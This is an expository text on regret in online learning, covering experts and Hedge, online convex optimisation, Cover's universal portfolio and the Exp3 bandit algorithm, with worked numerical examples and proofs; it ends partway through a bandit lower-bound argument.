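# Regret benchmarks in adversarial and changing environments, and their use in pricing and market making

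## The repeated decision game and how regret is measured

Online learning studies repeated decisions in which the learner finds out how good each decision was only after making it. For example, a commuter picks a road every morning, a shop sets a price for each customer, and a dealer in a financial market quotes one price to buy and another to sell. The past may be a poor guide to the next round. The standard way to score such a learner is regret. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss that a comparison strategy, chosen afterwards using the full record, would have had on the same events.

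The game has much the same shape in every version. It lasts T rounds, and T is the horizon. The learner has K actions to choose from, and each round goes as follows:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The environment gives every action a loss between 0 and 1.
3. The learner suffers the loss of the chosen action and receives some feedback about the losses.

Economists often write the game in terms of payoffs instead of losses, as Hartline (2026) does in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. This changes little besides the signs. The cap on losses matters because without it, as Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, the environment could make the first round's loss so large relative to all the others that no later play would make up for it.

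### Static regret

A learner's total loss means little by itself. Hazan considers a choice between two actions, one right and one wrong in each round. Tossing a coin produces T/2 mistakes on average, and no method can guarantee fewer on every possible sequence. A total of T/2 could therefore come from a bad learner or from an impossible sequence. To separate the two, the theory subtracts the loss of a *comparator*, a strategy chosen with hindsight. The simplest comparator plays one action in all T rounds, namely the best such action for the sequence that actually occurred. Regret against it is *static regret*:

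R(T) = [ℓ₁(a₁) + ℓ₂(a₂) + … + ℓ_T(a_T)] − min over a of [ℓ₁(a) + ℓ₂(a) + … + ℓ_T(a)]

Here ℓ_t(a) is the loss of action a in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took in that round.

Suppose a commuter with two roads to work follows a crude rule, taking the highway on the first day and then, each day after, whichever road was faster the day before. Each day's loss is the delay, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

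| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the highway | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Loss on the back road | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Commuter's choice | highway | highway | back road | highway | back road | |
| Commuter's loss | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

The back road is the better fixed choice, so the static regret is 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6, or 0.12 a day. Static regret can also be negative. A commuter who happened to take the highway on days 1, 3 and 5 and the back road on days 2 and 4 would have lost 1.6, for a static regret of 1.6 − 2.3 = −0.7.

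Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, uses ordinary statistics to motivate the comparison with a single fixed action. If the data come from one unchanging probability distribution, the best possible strategy is to repeat a single choice, so that choice is the natural benchmark. Orabona then drops the assumption about the data but keeps the benchmark.

A learner that starts out ignorant can't be expected to have zero regret, so the usual goal is *sublinear* regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T. The average regret per round, R(T)/T, then shrinks towards zero, and over a long run the learner's average loss catches up with the comparator's. Orabona calls an algorithm "no-regret" when it achieves this against every fixed comparator. The name is a little misleading, since total regret may still grow without limit. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, by Blum and Mansour,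 describes a client who buys a decision program and later complains that some simple alternative would have lost much less. If the program has sublinear regret, the client may still have lost more in total than with the alternative, but the difference per round becomes very small over a long run.

How fast average regret shrinks depends on how fast total regret grows with T. At T = 1,000,000, regret of √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 0.01 per round. Regret of ln T, which is achievable for some curved losses, is about 14 in total. Regret of T/2 is 500,000, and the average stays at 0.5 however long the game lasts. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds at √T and eight times as many at T^(2/3).

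These figures leave out constants. Once T is large, O(√T) means at most some constant times √T, and Ω(√T) means at least some constant times √T. The constant often depends on the number of actions, and in a short game it can matter more than the exponent on T.

The *minimax rate* of a problem is the regret of the best algorithm in whichever environment is worst for it. An upper bound on this rate is a proof that some algorithm's regret stays below a given level in every environment. A matching lower bound is a proof that every algorithm has at least that much regret in some environment. A game with one round and two actions, A and B, can be solved by hand. One action loses 1 and the other loses 0. A learner certain to pick A has regret 1 if A is the action that loses 1. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1/2 in either case, and any other odds give a higher expected regret in one of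 the two cases, so the minimax regret is 1/2.

Orabona's historical notes credit the statistician Leonard Savage with introducing the concept of regret, for single decisions, in 1951. Savage disliked the word "regret", which John Milnor seems to have suggested. James Hannan extended the concept to repeated games in 1957. Chen (1997), in *Applications of Play Against Past Strategies in Repetitions of a Game*, describes Hannan's benchmark as the best simple strategy for a player who knew how often the opponent had made each choice. According to Gilliland's *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision*, the average regret of Hannan's procedures after n rounds is of order n^(−1/2) whatever the opponent does, so the total is of order √n. In the 1990s computer scientists including Littlestone, Warmuth, Cesa-Bianchi and Vovk studied the same problem as *prediction with expert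 advice*, where each action means following one of several experts. According to *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (2010), Hannan's method later reappeared in that field.

### Feedback and adversaries

The commuter's rule requires knowing yesterday's delay on both roads, which a traffic app could supply. This is *full feedback*, in which the learner sees the loss of every action after each round. A commuter without the app knows only how long their own trip took. This is *bandit feedback*, in which the learner sees only the loss of the action taken. The name comes from slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits.

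In the foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a program that sorts items into ten categories. With full feedback, the program receives the correct category. With bandit feedback, it is told only whether its guess was right, so a wrong guess leaves nine possible categories. Other kinds of feedback exist, as with a spam filter whose users can correct it only on emails that reach the inbox.

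The regret formula is the same in all these cases. A learner with bandit feedback is still compared with the best action under all the losses, including those it never saw. It therefore has to spend some rounds checking actions that look inferior, which can add to its regret.

The literature calls the environment an *adversary*, even when it is something impersonal like traffic, because the guarantees have to hold on the worst sequence of losses. An *oblivious adversary* fixes the losses for all T rounds before the game starts. Its choice may depend on the learner's full algorithm, but not on the outcomes of the algorithm's random draws. An *adaptive adversary* may choose each round's losses in response to the learner's past actions. The weather can be treated as oblivious because it doesn't depend on what the learner did, while a rival shop may react to yesterday's prices.

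Static regret needs careful interpretation when the adversary is adaptive, because it evaluates the comparator on the losses that occurred, which were partly a reaction to the learner. Suppose a shop cuts its price and a rival responds by cutting too. Static regret compares the shop's earnings with what a steady high price would have earned against the rival's lower price, even though the rival might never have cut if the shop had kept its price high. *Policy regret* accounts for such reactions.

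### Why the learner has to randomise

An obvious rule, *follow-the-leader*, is to take whichever action has the lowest total loss so far. Hartline notes that it is optimal when payoffs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Against an adversary, it can lose the maximum in every round. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, with ties going to A. In odd rounds A loses 1 and B loses 0, and in even rounds A loses 0 and B loses 1. The learner starts with A and loses 1. B is now ahead, so the learner switches to B and loses 1 again. The totals are then tied, and the cycle repeats. After an even number of rounds T, the learner has lost T, while always playing A or always playing B would have lost only T/2.

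An adversary can force any deterministic rule to have regret that grows linearly with T. The rule computes its next action from the record, so an adversary that knows the rule can compute the action too, give it a loss of 1 and give every other action 0. The learner then loses T in total. Blum and Mansour note that these T losses are spread over K actions, so some action has a total loss of at most T/K, and the regret is at least T(1 − 1/K). With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 1,000 and the best fixed action loses at most 100. The adversary need not be adaptive, because it can simulate the rule and set every loss before round 1. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) calls this argument Cover's impossibility result.

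An adversary cannot be certain which action a randomising learner will play. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.3, a loss of 1 on that action adds 0.3 to the learner's expected loss but 1 to the action's own total as a possible comparator. On the alternating sequence above, a learner that tosses a fair coin every round loses T/2 on average, exactly as much as either action, so its expected regret is zero. But if A always loses 0 and B always loses 1, the coin-tossing learner still loses T/2 on average, while the comparator loses nothing. The learner therefore has to move probability towards the better actions, but gradually, so that the adversary cannot exploit the changes. Hedge, the standard algorithm for full feedback, does this with exponential weights. For randomised learners, "regret" normally means expected regret, averaged over the learner's own draws.

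All of this depends on the actions being discrete. In Orabona's opening example, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the adversary reveals the true number, and the loss is the squared error. Follow-the-leader in this game guesses the average of all past numbers. It is deterministic, yet its regret never exceeds 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 59 after a million rounds. This bound holds even if the adversary picks its number after seeing the guess.

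The rule works because the best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers, and the new number in round t can shift that average by at most 1/t. A learner that is always one round behind therefore incurs at most about 4/t extra loss in round t, which adds up to roughly 4 ln T over T rounds. With two separate actions, however, the leader can switch from one action to the other in any round, however late.

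### Why the comparator cannot be the best action of every round

Static regret is a modest target. Over the five commuting days, the faster road of each day adds up to 1.6, well below the 2.3 of the back road. But no learner can guarantee to match the best action of each round on every sequence, even with full feedback and random choices. Suppose that in each round the environment draws one action at random, gives it a loss of 0 and gives all the others a loss of 1. Past rounds carry no information about the next draw, so any learner picks the zero-loss action with probability 1/K and loses T(1 − 1/K) on average, while the best action of each round loses nothing. Blum and Mansour prove the same bound with an adversary that places the zero on whichever action the learner is least likely to play.

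With two actions, then, every algorithm can suffer regret of T/2 against this comparator. A learner that picks uniformly at random never does worse, since its expected loss in any round exceeds the best action's by at most 1 − 1/K. Even the most sophisticated algorithm therefore has no better worst-case regret against this comparator than random guessing. Static regret can still distinguish them. On the random sequence, each fixed action also loses about T(1 − 1/K), so a learner that cannot predict the sequence has little static regret.

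The comparator therefore has to be restricted. Limiting it to a single action makes sense when one action is good throughout. When the best action changes, a learner can match every fixed action and still do badly, and Orabona acknowledges that on arbitrary sequences a single choice is no longer obviously the right competitor. Less restricted comparators may switch actions at most S times, or may move as long as their total movement, or the total change in the environment, stays within a budget. Adaptive regret instead compares the learner with the best fixed action on every block of consecutive rounds.

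The choice of comparator can change the measured regret considerably. For the commuter, the best plan with one change of road loses 2.0, the best with two changes loses 1.8, and the best with four loses 1.6. The commuter's total loss of 2.9 over the five days therefore gives a regret of 0.6 against the best fixed road, 0.9 if the comparator may change once, 1.1 if it may change twice, and 1.3 if it may change every day. Giving the comparator more freedom makes low regret harder to achieve but more valuable. In each decision problem, the difficulty is finding how much freedom the comparator can have before regret becomes linear in T again.

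## Choosing among experts and convex decisions with full feedback

In the simplest of the decision problems, a learner chooses among N experts with full feedback and is scored against the best single expert. An expert can be anything that proposes an action, such as a forecaster, a trading rule or one of the commuter's roads.

### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised, keeps a weight w(i) for each expert i. Every weight starts at 1. Writing W_t for the sum of the weights in round t, the learner then does the following:

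1. It picks expert i with probability p_t(i) = w_t(i) / W_t.
2. It sees the loss ℓ_t(i) of every expert.
3. It sets w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i) · e^(−η ℓ_t(i)).

The positive number η is the learning rate. If η is nearly zero, the learner picks experts almost uniformly at random, whatever their past losses. If η is very large, Hedge puts nearly all the weight on the expert with the lowest loss so far and behaves almost like follow-the-leader.

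With a moderate η, Hedge has low regret on the alternating sequence where follow-the-leader failed. When η = 0.0235, Hedge uses equal weights in each odd round and puts probability 0.506 on B in each even round. Its expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 29, compared with 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

The proof that this works on every sequence tracks the total weight W_t as a *potential*, a single quantity that links the learner's loss to the best expert's. Let H be Hedge's total expected loss, h_t its expected loss in round t, and L* the best expert's total loss.

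1. At the start W_1 = N. At the end the total weight is at least the best expert's own weight, so W_{T+1} ≥ e^(−ηL*).
2. In each round the total weight shrinks by the factor Σ p_t(i) e^(−η ℓ_t(i)), which is the average of e^(−η · loss) over the learner's random choice. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities between 0 and 1, caps this average at e^(−η h_t + η²/8).
3. Multiplying over all rounds gives e^(−ηL*) ≤ W_{T+1} ≤ N · e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
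4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives H − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of starting out ignorant, which a fast learner pays off sooner. The second is the cost of reacting to noise, and it grows with η. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), the setting in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022), and the bound becomes

R(T) ≤ √((T/2) ln N).

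With N = 10 and T = 10,000, η is about 0.043 and each term is about 53.7, so the regret is at most about 107, or 0.011 per round. At this learning rate, an expert that has fallen 16 full losses behind another has half the other's weight, and one that has fallen 100 behind has about a seventieth. The bound grows slowly with the number of experts and is 263 for a million of them. Its constant depends on the proof. A version in Hazan replaces Hoeffding's lemma with a cruder inequality and gives a bound of about 303 for the same ten experts.

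The formula for η requires knowing T in advance. A learner that doesn't know T can lower the rate over time. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the rate η_t = 2√(ln N / t) keeps regret below √(T ln N) for every T simultaneously. For the ten experts, this bound is 152 instead of 107.

Regret can also be much lower when one expert is very good. For losses of 0 or 1, Hazan shows that randomised weighted majority, a close relative of Hedge, makes at most (1 + ε)L* + (ln N)/ε mistakes in expectation, where ε corresponds to η. If the best of ten experts makes only 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the right ε brings the bound on regret down to about 30. Choosing that ε requires knowing roughly how good the best expert is, though there are ways around this. Drawing an expert at random removes a factor of two from the bound for the older deterministic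 version, which follows the weighted majority and is guaranteed only to make no more than about twice the best expert's mistakes.

### Why no algorithm does better

Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin for every expert in every round to assign a loss of 0 or 1. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every algorithm loses T/2 on average. Each expert also loses T/2 on average, but regret is measured against the expert with the smallest total loss. An expert's total has a standard deviation of √T/2, which is 50 when T = 10,000, and the smallest of ten totals is typically about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Every algorithm therefore has an average regret of about 77 over these sequences, so for each algorithm there is some sequence on which its regret is at least that large.

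For large N, the luckiest expert's loss is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean, so the regret is about √((T/2) ln N). This matches Hedge's upper bound, including the constant (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). *Numerical solution of a PDE arising from prediction with expert advice* (2024) notes that Hedge is optimal as N and T both grow, but not for a fixed number of experts. For ten experts, the argument gives a lower bound of 77, while Hedge's upper bound is 107.

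Closing such gaps exactly is hard. Cover solved the game for two experts, but according to *An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (2026), exact strategies for more than two remained unknown for the next fifty years. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (2026) finds that the minimax regret with five experts approaches 0.69√T. At T = 10,000 that is 69, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 90 and the 58 from independent coin tosses, so independent coin tosses are not the worst environment. For four experts, one optimal adversary, known as COMB, ranks the experts by their record and then tosses one coin to decide whether the odd-ranked or the even-ranked ones will be right. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that COMB stays asymptotically optimal for any number of experts. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*,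 proved that with six or more experts no single rank-based strategy of this kind is optimal in every position. These results concern only the constant, since the rate √(T ln N) has been settled for decades.

### From experts to convex decisions

Hedge's regret grows very slowly with N, but its running time grows in proportion to N because it updates every weight in every round. A driver who passes 40 junctions and chooses between two roads at each has 2^40 possible routes, about a trillion. Treating each route as an expert gives a regret bound of only 372 over 10,000 trips, but requires a trillion weights. Describing the decision by the probability of using each stretch of road takes much less computation, because it needs only about 80 numbers.

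*Online convex optimisation* covers problems like this one. The learner picks a point x_t from a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The environment then reveals a convex loss function f_t, one whose graph never falls below its tangents. The experts problem is the special case in which x_t lists the probabilities of choosing each of the N experts and f_t(x_t) is the expected loss. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) motivates the problem with factories and farms, which must decide what to produce before they know what it will be worth.

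Zinkevich's algorithm, *online gradient descent*, takes a step downhill on the loss it has just seen:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t − η g_t)

Here g_t is the gradient of f_t at x_t, which points in the direction where f_t increases fastest. Π moves any point outside the set to the nearest point in it. Let D be the largest distance between two points of the set, G the largest possible length of a gradient, u any fixed comparator, and d_t the distance from x_t to u. The proof uses d_t² to measure progress.

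1. Since f_t lies above its tangent at x_t, f_t(x_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (x_t − u).
2. Expanding the square gives d_{t+1}² ≤ d_t² − 2η g_t · (x_t − u) + η²G². The projection Π can only bring the point closer to u.
3. Rearranged, this reads g_t · (x_t − u) ≤ (d_t² − d_{t+1}²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.
4. Summing over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and the last, so R(T) ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

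The step size η = D/(G√T) minimizes the regret bound, giving DG√T. If T is unknown, using step size D/(G√t) in round t gives a bound of (3/2)DG√T.

The step size η involves the same tradeoff as Hedge's learning rate. Streeter and McMahan (2010), in *Less Regret via Online Conditioning*, give one example where a large η does badly and one where a small η does. Both are easy to work out when decisions lie between 0 and 1, slopes have size 1 and there are 10,000 rounds. In the first game, the best decision is a point just above 0, and the loss is the distance from it. A learner that starts at 0 keeps overshooting this point, alternating between 0 and η. In the second game, the loss is −x in every round, so the best decision is 1, and the learner moves towards it by only η a round.

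| Step size | Regret from overshooting | Regret from climbing too slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,500 | about 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 50 | about 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | about 5,000 |

The recommended step is 0.01, and its guarantee is 100.

One step size may not suit every coordinate of the decision. Streeter and McMahan predict clicks on search advertisements, where some queries are orders of magnitude more common than others. A step large enough to learn anything about the rare queries makes predictions for the popular ones fluctuate widely. They construct problems in which any single non-increasing step-size schedule has regret of order T^(2/3), while a separate schedule for each coordinate has regret of order √T.

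The shape of the decision set also affects which algorithm has the better bound. For probabilities over N experts, D is √2 and G can be as large as √N, so gradient descent's bound is √(2NT). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, that is 447, compared with 107 for Hedge. Hedge is better suited to this set because its multiplicative updates make the bound grow only as √(ln N), while gradient descent's additive updates make it grow as √N.

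The rate √T is again the best possible. Suppose the learner chooses x between −1 and 1 each round, and a fair coin decides whether the loss is x or −x. The learner's expected loss is 0 whatever it does. The better of the two endpoints gains the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which averages about 0.8√T, or 80 after 10,000 rounds. Hazan extends this argument to show that any algorithm can have regret of order DG√T, even when the losses come from one unchanging distribution.

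### Curved losses and the online Newton step

The losses in the coin-tossing game are linear, so the best fixed decision is always at one end of the range. A single toss can move it to the other end when heads and tails are nearly tied. When the losses are bowl-shaped, the best fixed decision moves by only about 1/t in round t, as in Orabona's number-guessing game.

Suppose each loss curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction, a property called *strong convexity*. Step 1 of the proof above then improves by −(α/2)d_t². With a step size of 1/(αt), the terms in d_t² cancel exactly in every round, and only the terms in G² remain. They add up to

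R(T) ≤ (G²/2α)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) ≤ (G²/2α)(1 + ln T).

In the number-guessing game, α and G are both 2, so the bound is 1 + ln T. After 10,000 rounds that is about 10, while the general bound DG√T gives 200. Gradient descent with this step size is the same rule as follow-the-leader here, so this proof also improves the earlier bound of 4 + 4 ln T.

Many useful losses are curved in only some directions. An investor's loss, for example, is usually the negative logarithm of the growth in wealth. If two assets have the same return in some round, moving money between them doesn't change the loss, so the loss is flat in that direction. But it is curved in the direction in which it slopes. A loss f has this property, called *exp-concavity*, if e^(−αf) is concave for some α > 0. For the investor, e^(−f) is the growth factor, which is linear in the portfolio, so the loss is exp-concave with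 α = 1.

Elad Hazan, Amit Agarwal and Satyen Kale showed in 2007 that exp-concavity is enough for regret of order log T. Their algorithm, the *online Newton step*, keeps an n × n matrix A, where n is the number of coordinates of the decision. A starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner plays x_t and computes the gradient g_t of the loss.
2. It adds the matrix g_t g_tᵀ to A, which records how much slope it has seen in each direction.
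3. It moves from x_t to x_t − (1/γ)A⁻¹g_t, where γ is a constant that depends on α, D and G.
4. If this point lies outside the set, it returns to the closest point inside, with distance measured by A, so that movement in directions with a lot of past slope counts as longer.

With a single coordinate, A is roughly the sum of all squared gradients so far. If the gradients have similar sizes, the step shrinks like 1/t, as it did under strong convexity. With several coordinates, the algorithm shrinks its steps separately in each direction, only as fast as gradients accumulate there. The regret depends mainly on the sum of g_tᵀA⁻¹g_t, which is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in one dimension and at most about n ln T in n dimensions. Hazan's resulting bound is 5(1/α + GD) n ln T.

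The logarithmic Newton bound can be larger than the gradient descent bound for many rounds. With α, G and D all equal to 1 and ten coordinates, the Newton bound is about 920 after 10,000 rounds, while the gradient descent bound is 100. The Newton bound becomes the smaller one only after about two million rounds.

### Cover's portfolio problem

Thomas Cover's portfolio problem of 1991 is the standard example of a curved loss. In each round an investor divides their wealth among d assets and then sees the factor by which each price changed. Because prices are public, the investor has full feedback. The loss is the negative logarithm of the factor by which wealth grew. Cover made no statistical assumptions about prices, unlike classical portfolio theory, which estimates averages and correlations from past returns. The comparator is the best *constant rebalanced portfolio*, which trades after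 every round to restore fixed proportions. Regret is the logarithm of the ratio of the comparator's final wealth to the investor's, so a regret of ln 2 means the investor ends with half as much wealth as the comparator.

Hazan's book gives an example with two stocks. In odd rounds stock A doubles and stock B halves, and in even rounds A halves and B doubles, so both return to their starting prices every two rounds. An investor starts with $1 and rebalances to equal halves before each round. After the first round the holdings are worth $1.00 and $0.25, a total of $1.25. The investor then moves 37.5 cents from A to B, just before B doubles, and has $1.5625 after the second round. Wealth grows by 25% every round and reaches $86.74 after 20 rounds. If the stocks instead multiply by 1.8 and 0.5, each loses 10% every two rounds, but the mix still gains 15% a round.

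An investor can run Hedge with η = 1, treating each stock as an expert. A stock's weight is e to the power of minus its total loss, which is exactly the factor by which its price has grown. The investor's holdings therefore stay in proportion to the stocks' accumulated growth, as if the investor had put equal amounts of money into each stock at the start and never traded. Final wealth is the average of the stocks' final values, so it is at least 1/d of the best stock's. The regret is at most ln d, a bound that doesn't depend on T and appears in the University of Washington's *Online Convex Optimization* lecture slides. The ηT/8 term disappears from the potential argument because, with this loss and η = 1, the total weight grows by exactly the investor's growth factor in each round.

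Yet in the two-stock market this investor has only $1 after 20 rounds. The guarantee is excellent, but it only compares the investor with the best single stock, which also earned nothing.

Cover's *universal portfolio* applies the same idea to a larger set of experts. It divides the starting money evenly among all possible constant rebalanced portfolios and lets each one run. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the two-asset case, where the amount held in the first asset in any round is an average over all these portfolios, weighted by the wealth each has earned so far.

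Mixes close to the best one do almost as well, which gives a useful regret bound even though there are infinitely many mixes and the ln N bound is useless. If a mix puts a share 1 − 1/T of its money into the best mix and the rest anywhere, its wealth grows in each round by at least 1 − 1/T times the best mix's growth factor. After T rounds it has at least about 1/e, or 37%, of the best mix's wealth. Such mixes make up a fraction 1/T^(d−1) of all mixes. The universal portfolio starts with that fraction of its money in them, so its regret is at most about (d − 1) ln T + 1.

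In the two-stock market, the universal portfolio has $38.99 after 20 rounds, which is 45% of the best mix's wealth. After 100 rounds it has about 21%, but by then the best mix has multiplied its money nearly five billion times, and the universal portfolio is about seven rounds of growth behind.

Real markets grow far more slowly, and the guarantee is weak for them. For three assets, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) cites a result of Cover and Ordentlich that a version of the universal portfolio always keeps at least 1/(2T + 1) of the best mix's wealth. Over 2,500 trading days, about ten years, that is 1/5,001. The two-stock example shows that the portfolio can do much better than this worst-case bound, but the bound alone doesn't rule out disastrous losses over the decade. The model also ignores transaction costs, although the winning strategy in the example moves 30% of its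 wealth in every round.

Computing the universal portfolio exactly means averaging over all mixes of d assets, which is slow when d is large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list faster alternatives in *Universal Dynamic Portfolios*. VB-FTRL matches the optimal regret rate of d log T, but its computation per round is of order d²T, so it slows down as the number of rounds grows. The online Newton step takes order d³ computation per round regardless of T, but its guarantee requires bounded gradients. The gradients of the logarithmic loss are unbounded, since an investor who holds almost nothing in the only asset that survives a crash faces an enormous gradient.

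### The comparator class decides what the guarantee is worth

Both investors in the two-stock market have a valid regret guarantee, and after 20 rounds one has 39 times as much money as the other. The table gives their regret, measured as a difference in log wealth, against three classes of comparator.

| Comparator after 20 rounds | Its wealth | Regret of buying and holding | Regret of the universal portfolio |
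|---|---|---|---|
| Best single stock | $1 | 0 | −3.66 |
| Best constant rebalanced portfolio | $86.74 | 4.46 | 0.80 |
| Best stock in each round | $1,048,576 | 13.86 | 10.20 |

Buying and holding has no regret against single stocks, but its regret against rebalanced mixes grows linearly, by 0.22 per round. A single stock is a constant rebalanced portfolio with all its weight on that stock, so a guarantee against all mixes also covers all stocks. The regret bound for this wider class is larger, of order d log T instead of ln d. In this market, the universal portfolio still ends with exponentially more wealth than buying and holding. In a market where one stock rises steadily and the others stay flat, the best mix is that stock alone, so competing with all mixes weakens the guarantee without raising the benchmark.

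No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against a comparator that picks the best stock in each round. Comparators that may change their mix gradually fall between this one and the fixed mixes. Zhang and colleagues prove that the advantage of the logarithm's curvature generally disappears against these gradually changing comparators, and regret again grows with the square root of T for a given total amount of movement.

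## Learning when only the chosen action's loss is seen

Hedge updates every expert's weight in every round, so it needs to know every expert's loss. Many learners see only the loss of the action they chose. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a sender who must pick one of several network routes for data packets and finds out only how well the chosen route performed. Each route's performance also depends on everyone else's traffic, so it probably follows no fixed distribution.

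Statisticians had studied such bandit problems for decades, but they assumed that each action's payoffs came from its own fixed distribution. Auer and colleagues dropped this assumption and let an adversary choose the payoffs, as in the experts problem. The learner still competes with the best of its K fixed actions.

### Estimating the losses that the learner did not see

The learner can estimate the missing losses because it chooses its own probabilities. If it plays action a with probability p_t(a) in round t, it can use the estimate

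ℓ̂_t(a) = ℓ_t(a) / p_t(a) if it played a in that round, and 0 otherwise.

This method is called *importance weighting*. Suppose an action has a loss of 0.8 and the learner plays it with probability 0.1. The estimate is 0.8/0.1 = 8 when the learner plays the action and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.8. The same holds for every action, so the estimates are unbiased, even though each can be far off in any single round.

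The drawback is that the estimate can have high variance. In the example, its standard deviation is 2.4, three times the loss. If the learner plays the action with probability 0.001, the estimate is 800 when it isn't zero, and its standard deviation is about 25.

### The Exp3 algorithm

Exp3 is Hedge run on these estimates. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Every weight starts at 1, and each round goes as follows:

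1. The learner plays action a with probability p_t(a) = w_t(a) / W_t, where W_t is the sum of the weights.
2. It sees the loss of the action it played, and divides it by the probability of that action to get ℓ̂_t.
3. It multiplies the weight of that action by e^(−η ℓ̂_t) and leaves the other weights alone.

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate η is about 0.0068. If the learner's first action has a loss of 0.8, its estimated loss is 0.8/0.1 = 8 and its weight falls to 0.947. The probability of that action drops from 0.1 to 0.095, and the other nine rise slightly. An untried action keeps an estimated loss of zero and gains probability until the learner tries it, so the learner explores without a separate rule for doing so.

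The original version uses rewards instead of losses, so an untried action gets the worst estimate instead of the best. Auer and colleagues therefore made the learner pick uniformly at random in a small fraction γ of rounds, so that it wouldn't miss an action that started badly and improved later. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), Gilles Stoltz noted in 2005 that this extra exploration is unnecessary.

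The proof repeats the potential argument for Hedge, with estimated losses in place of real ones. Let k be any fixed action.

1. At the start W_1 = K. At the end the total weight is at least k's own weight, which is e^(−η · k's total estimated loss).
2. In each round the total weight shrinks by the factor Σ p_t(a) e^(−η ℓ̂_t(a)). The estimates can be far above 1, so the version of Hoeffding's lemma used for Hedge doesn't apply. The inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for all x ≥ 0, caps the factor at 1 − η Σ p_t(a) ℓ̂_t(a) + (η²/2) Σ p_t(a) ℓ̂_t(a)².
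3. Only the action played contributes to these sums. The first sum equals the loss that the learner really suffered. The second is at most 1/p_t(a_t), where a_t is the action played.
4. The learner plays each action a with probability p_t(a), so 1/p_t(a_t) averages Σ p_t(a) · 1/p_t(a) = K.
5. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and averaging over the learner's draws gives an expected regret of at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

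The two terms are equal at η = √(2 ln K / (KT)), and the bound becomes

R(T) ≤ √(2KT ln K).

The high variance is tolerable because of step 4. An action with probability 0.001 can have an estimate of 1,000, whose square is a million. But the learner plays it only about once in a thousand rounds, and the sum multiplies the square by another 0.001, so the action adds at most 1 on average. The same is true of each of the K actions, so the sum is at most K on average. With full feedback it is at most 1.

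If T is unknown, a learning rate that falls over time gives a bound of 2√(KT ln K). For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 960, compared with 679 when T is known. The original reward version has a constant of 2.63 instead of √2, but its bound can use any known upper limit on the best action's total reward in place of T, which is useful when rewards are rare. If the learner knows that no action can earn more than 1,000 in the 10,000 rounds, that bound falls from about 1,260 to about 400.

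All these bounds are on average regret, and regret in a single run can be much higher. Auer and colleagues note that the variance of an estimate can reach about √T. The variance of the learner's total over the whole game can then be about T^(3/2), so its regret might be as large as T^(3/4). Their variant Exp3.P fixes this by adding a bonus to each action's estimated reward, with a larger bonus for actions the learner rarely plays. The estimates are no longer unbiased, but they are unlikely to be much too low for a good action. *Regret Analysis* gives a bound of 5.15√(KT ln(K/δ)) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten actions, 10,000 rounds and a probability of 99%, the bound is about 4,280, or 0.43 per round, so the guarantee is weak until the game is much longer.

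### Why bandit regret grows with √K

Suppose each action has its own coin, and a toss in every round decides whether its loss is 0 or 1. All the coins are fair except one, chosen at random before the game, which gives a loss of 1 with probability 1/2 − ε. Over T rounds, a learner that never plays this action loses εT more on average than one that always plays it. The action is easy to find if ε is large, and missing it adds little loss if ε is tiny. The worst case is an intermediate ε that the learner can barely detect.

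With bandit feedback, playing one action gives no information about the others. Over T rounds, the learner plays each of the K actions T/K times on average. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 plays each, after which the observed loss rate of a fair coin has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so an advantage of about that size can go unnoticed. In general, the standard deviation is about ½√(K/T), and missing an advantage of that size for T rounds leads to regret of order √(KT).

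Auer and colleagues make this precise by comparing the learner's record in this game with its record in a game where all the coins are fair. The two records differ only through the rounds in which the learner plays the good action, and some action gets few plays when all the coins are fair. For small ε, the resulting lower bound on regret is about

εT · (1 − 1/K − ε√(T/K)).

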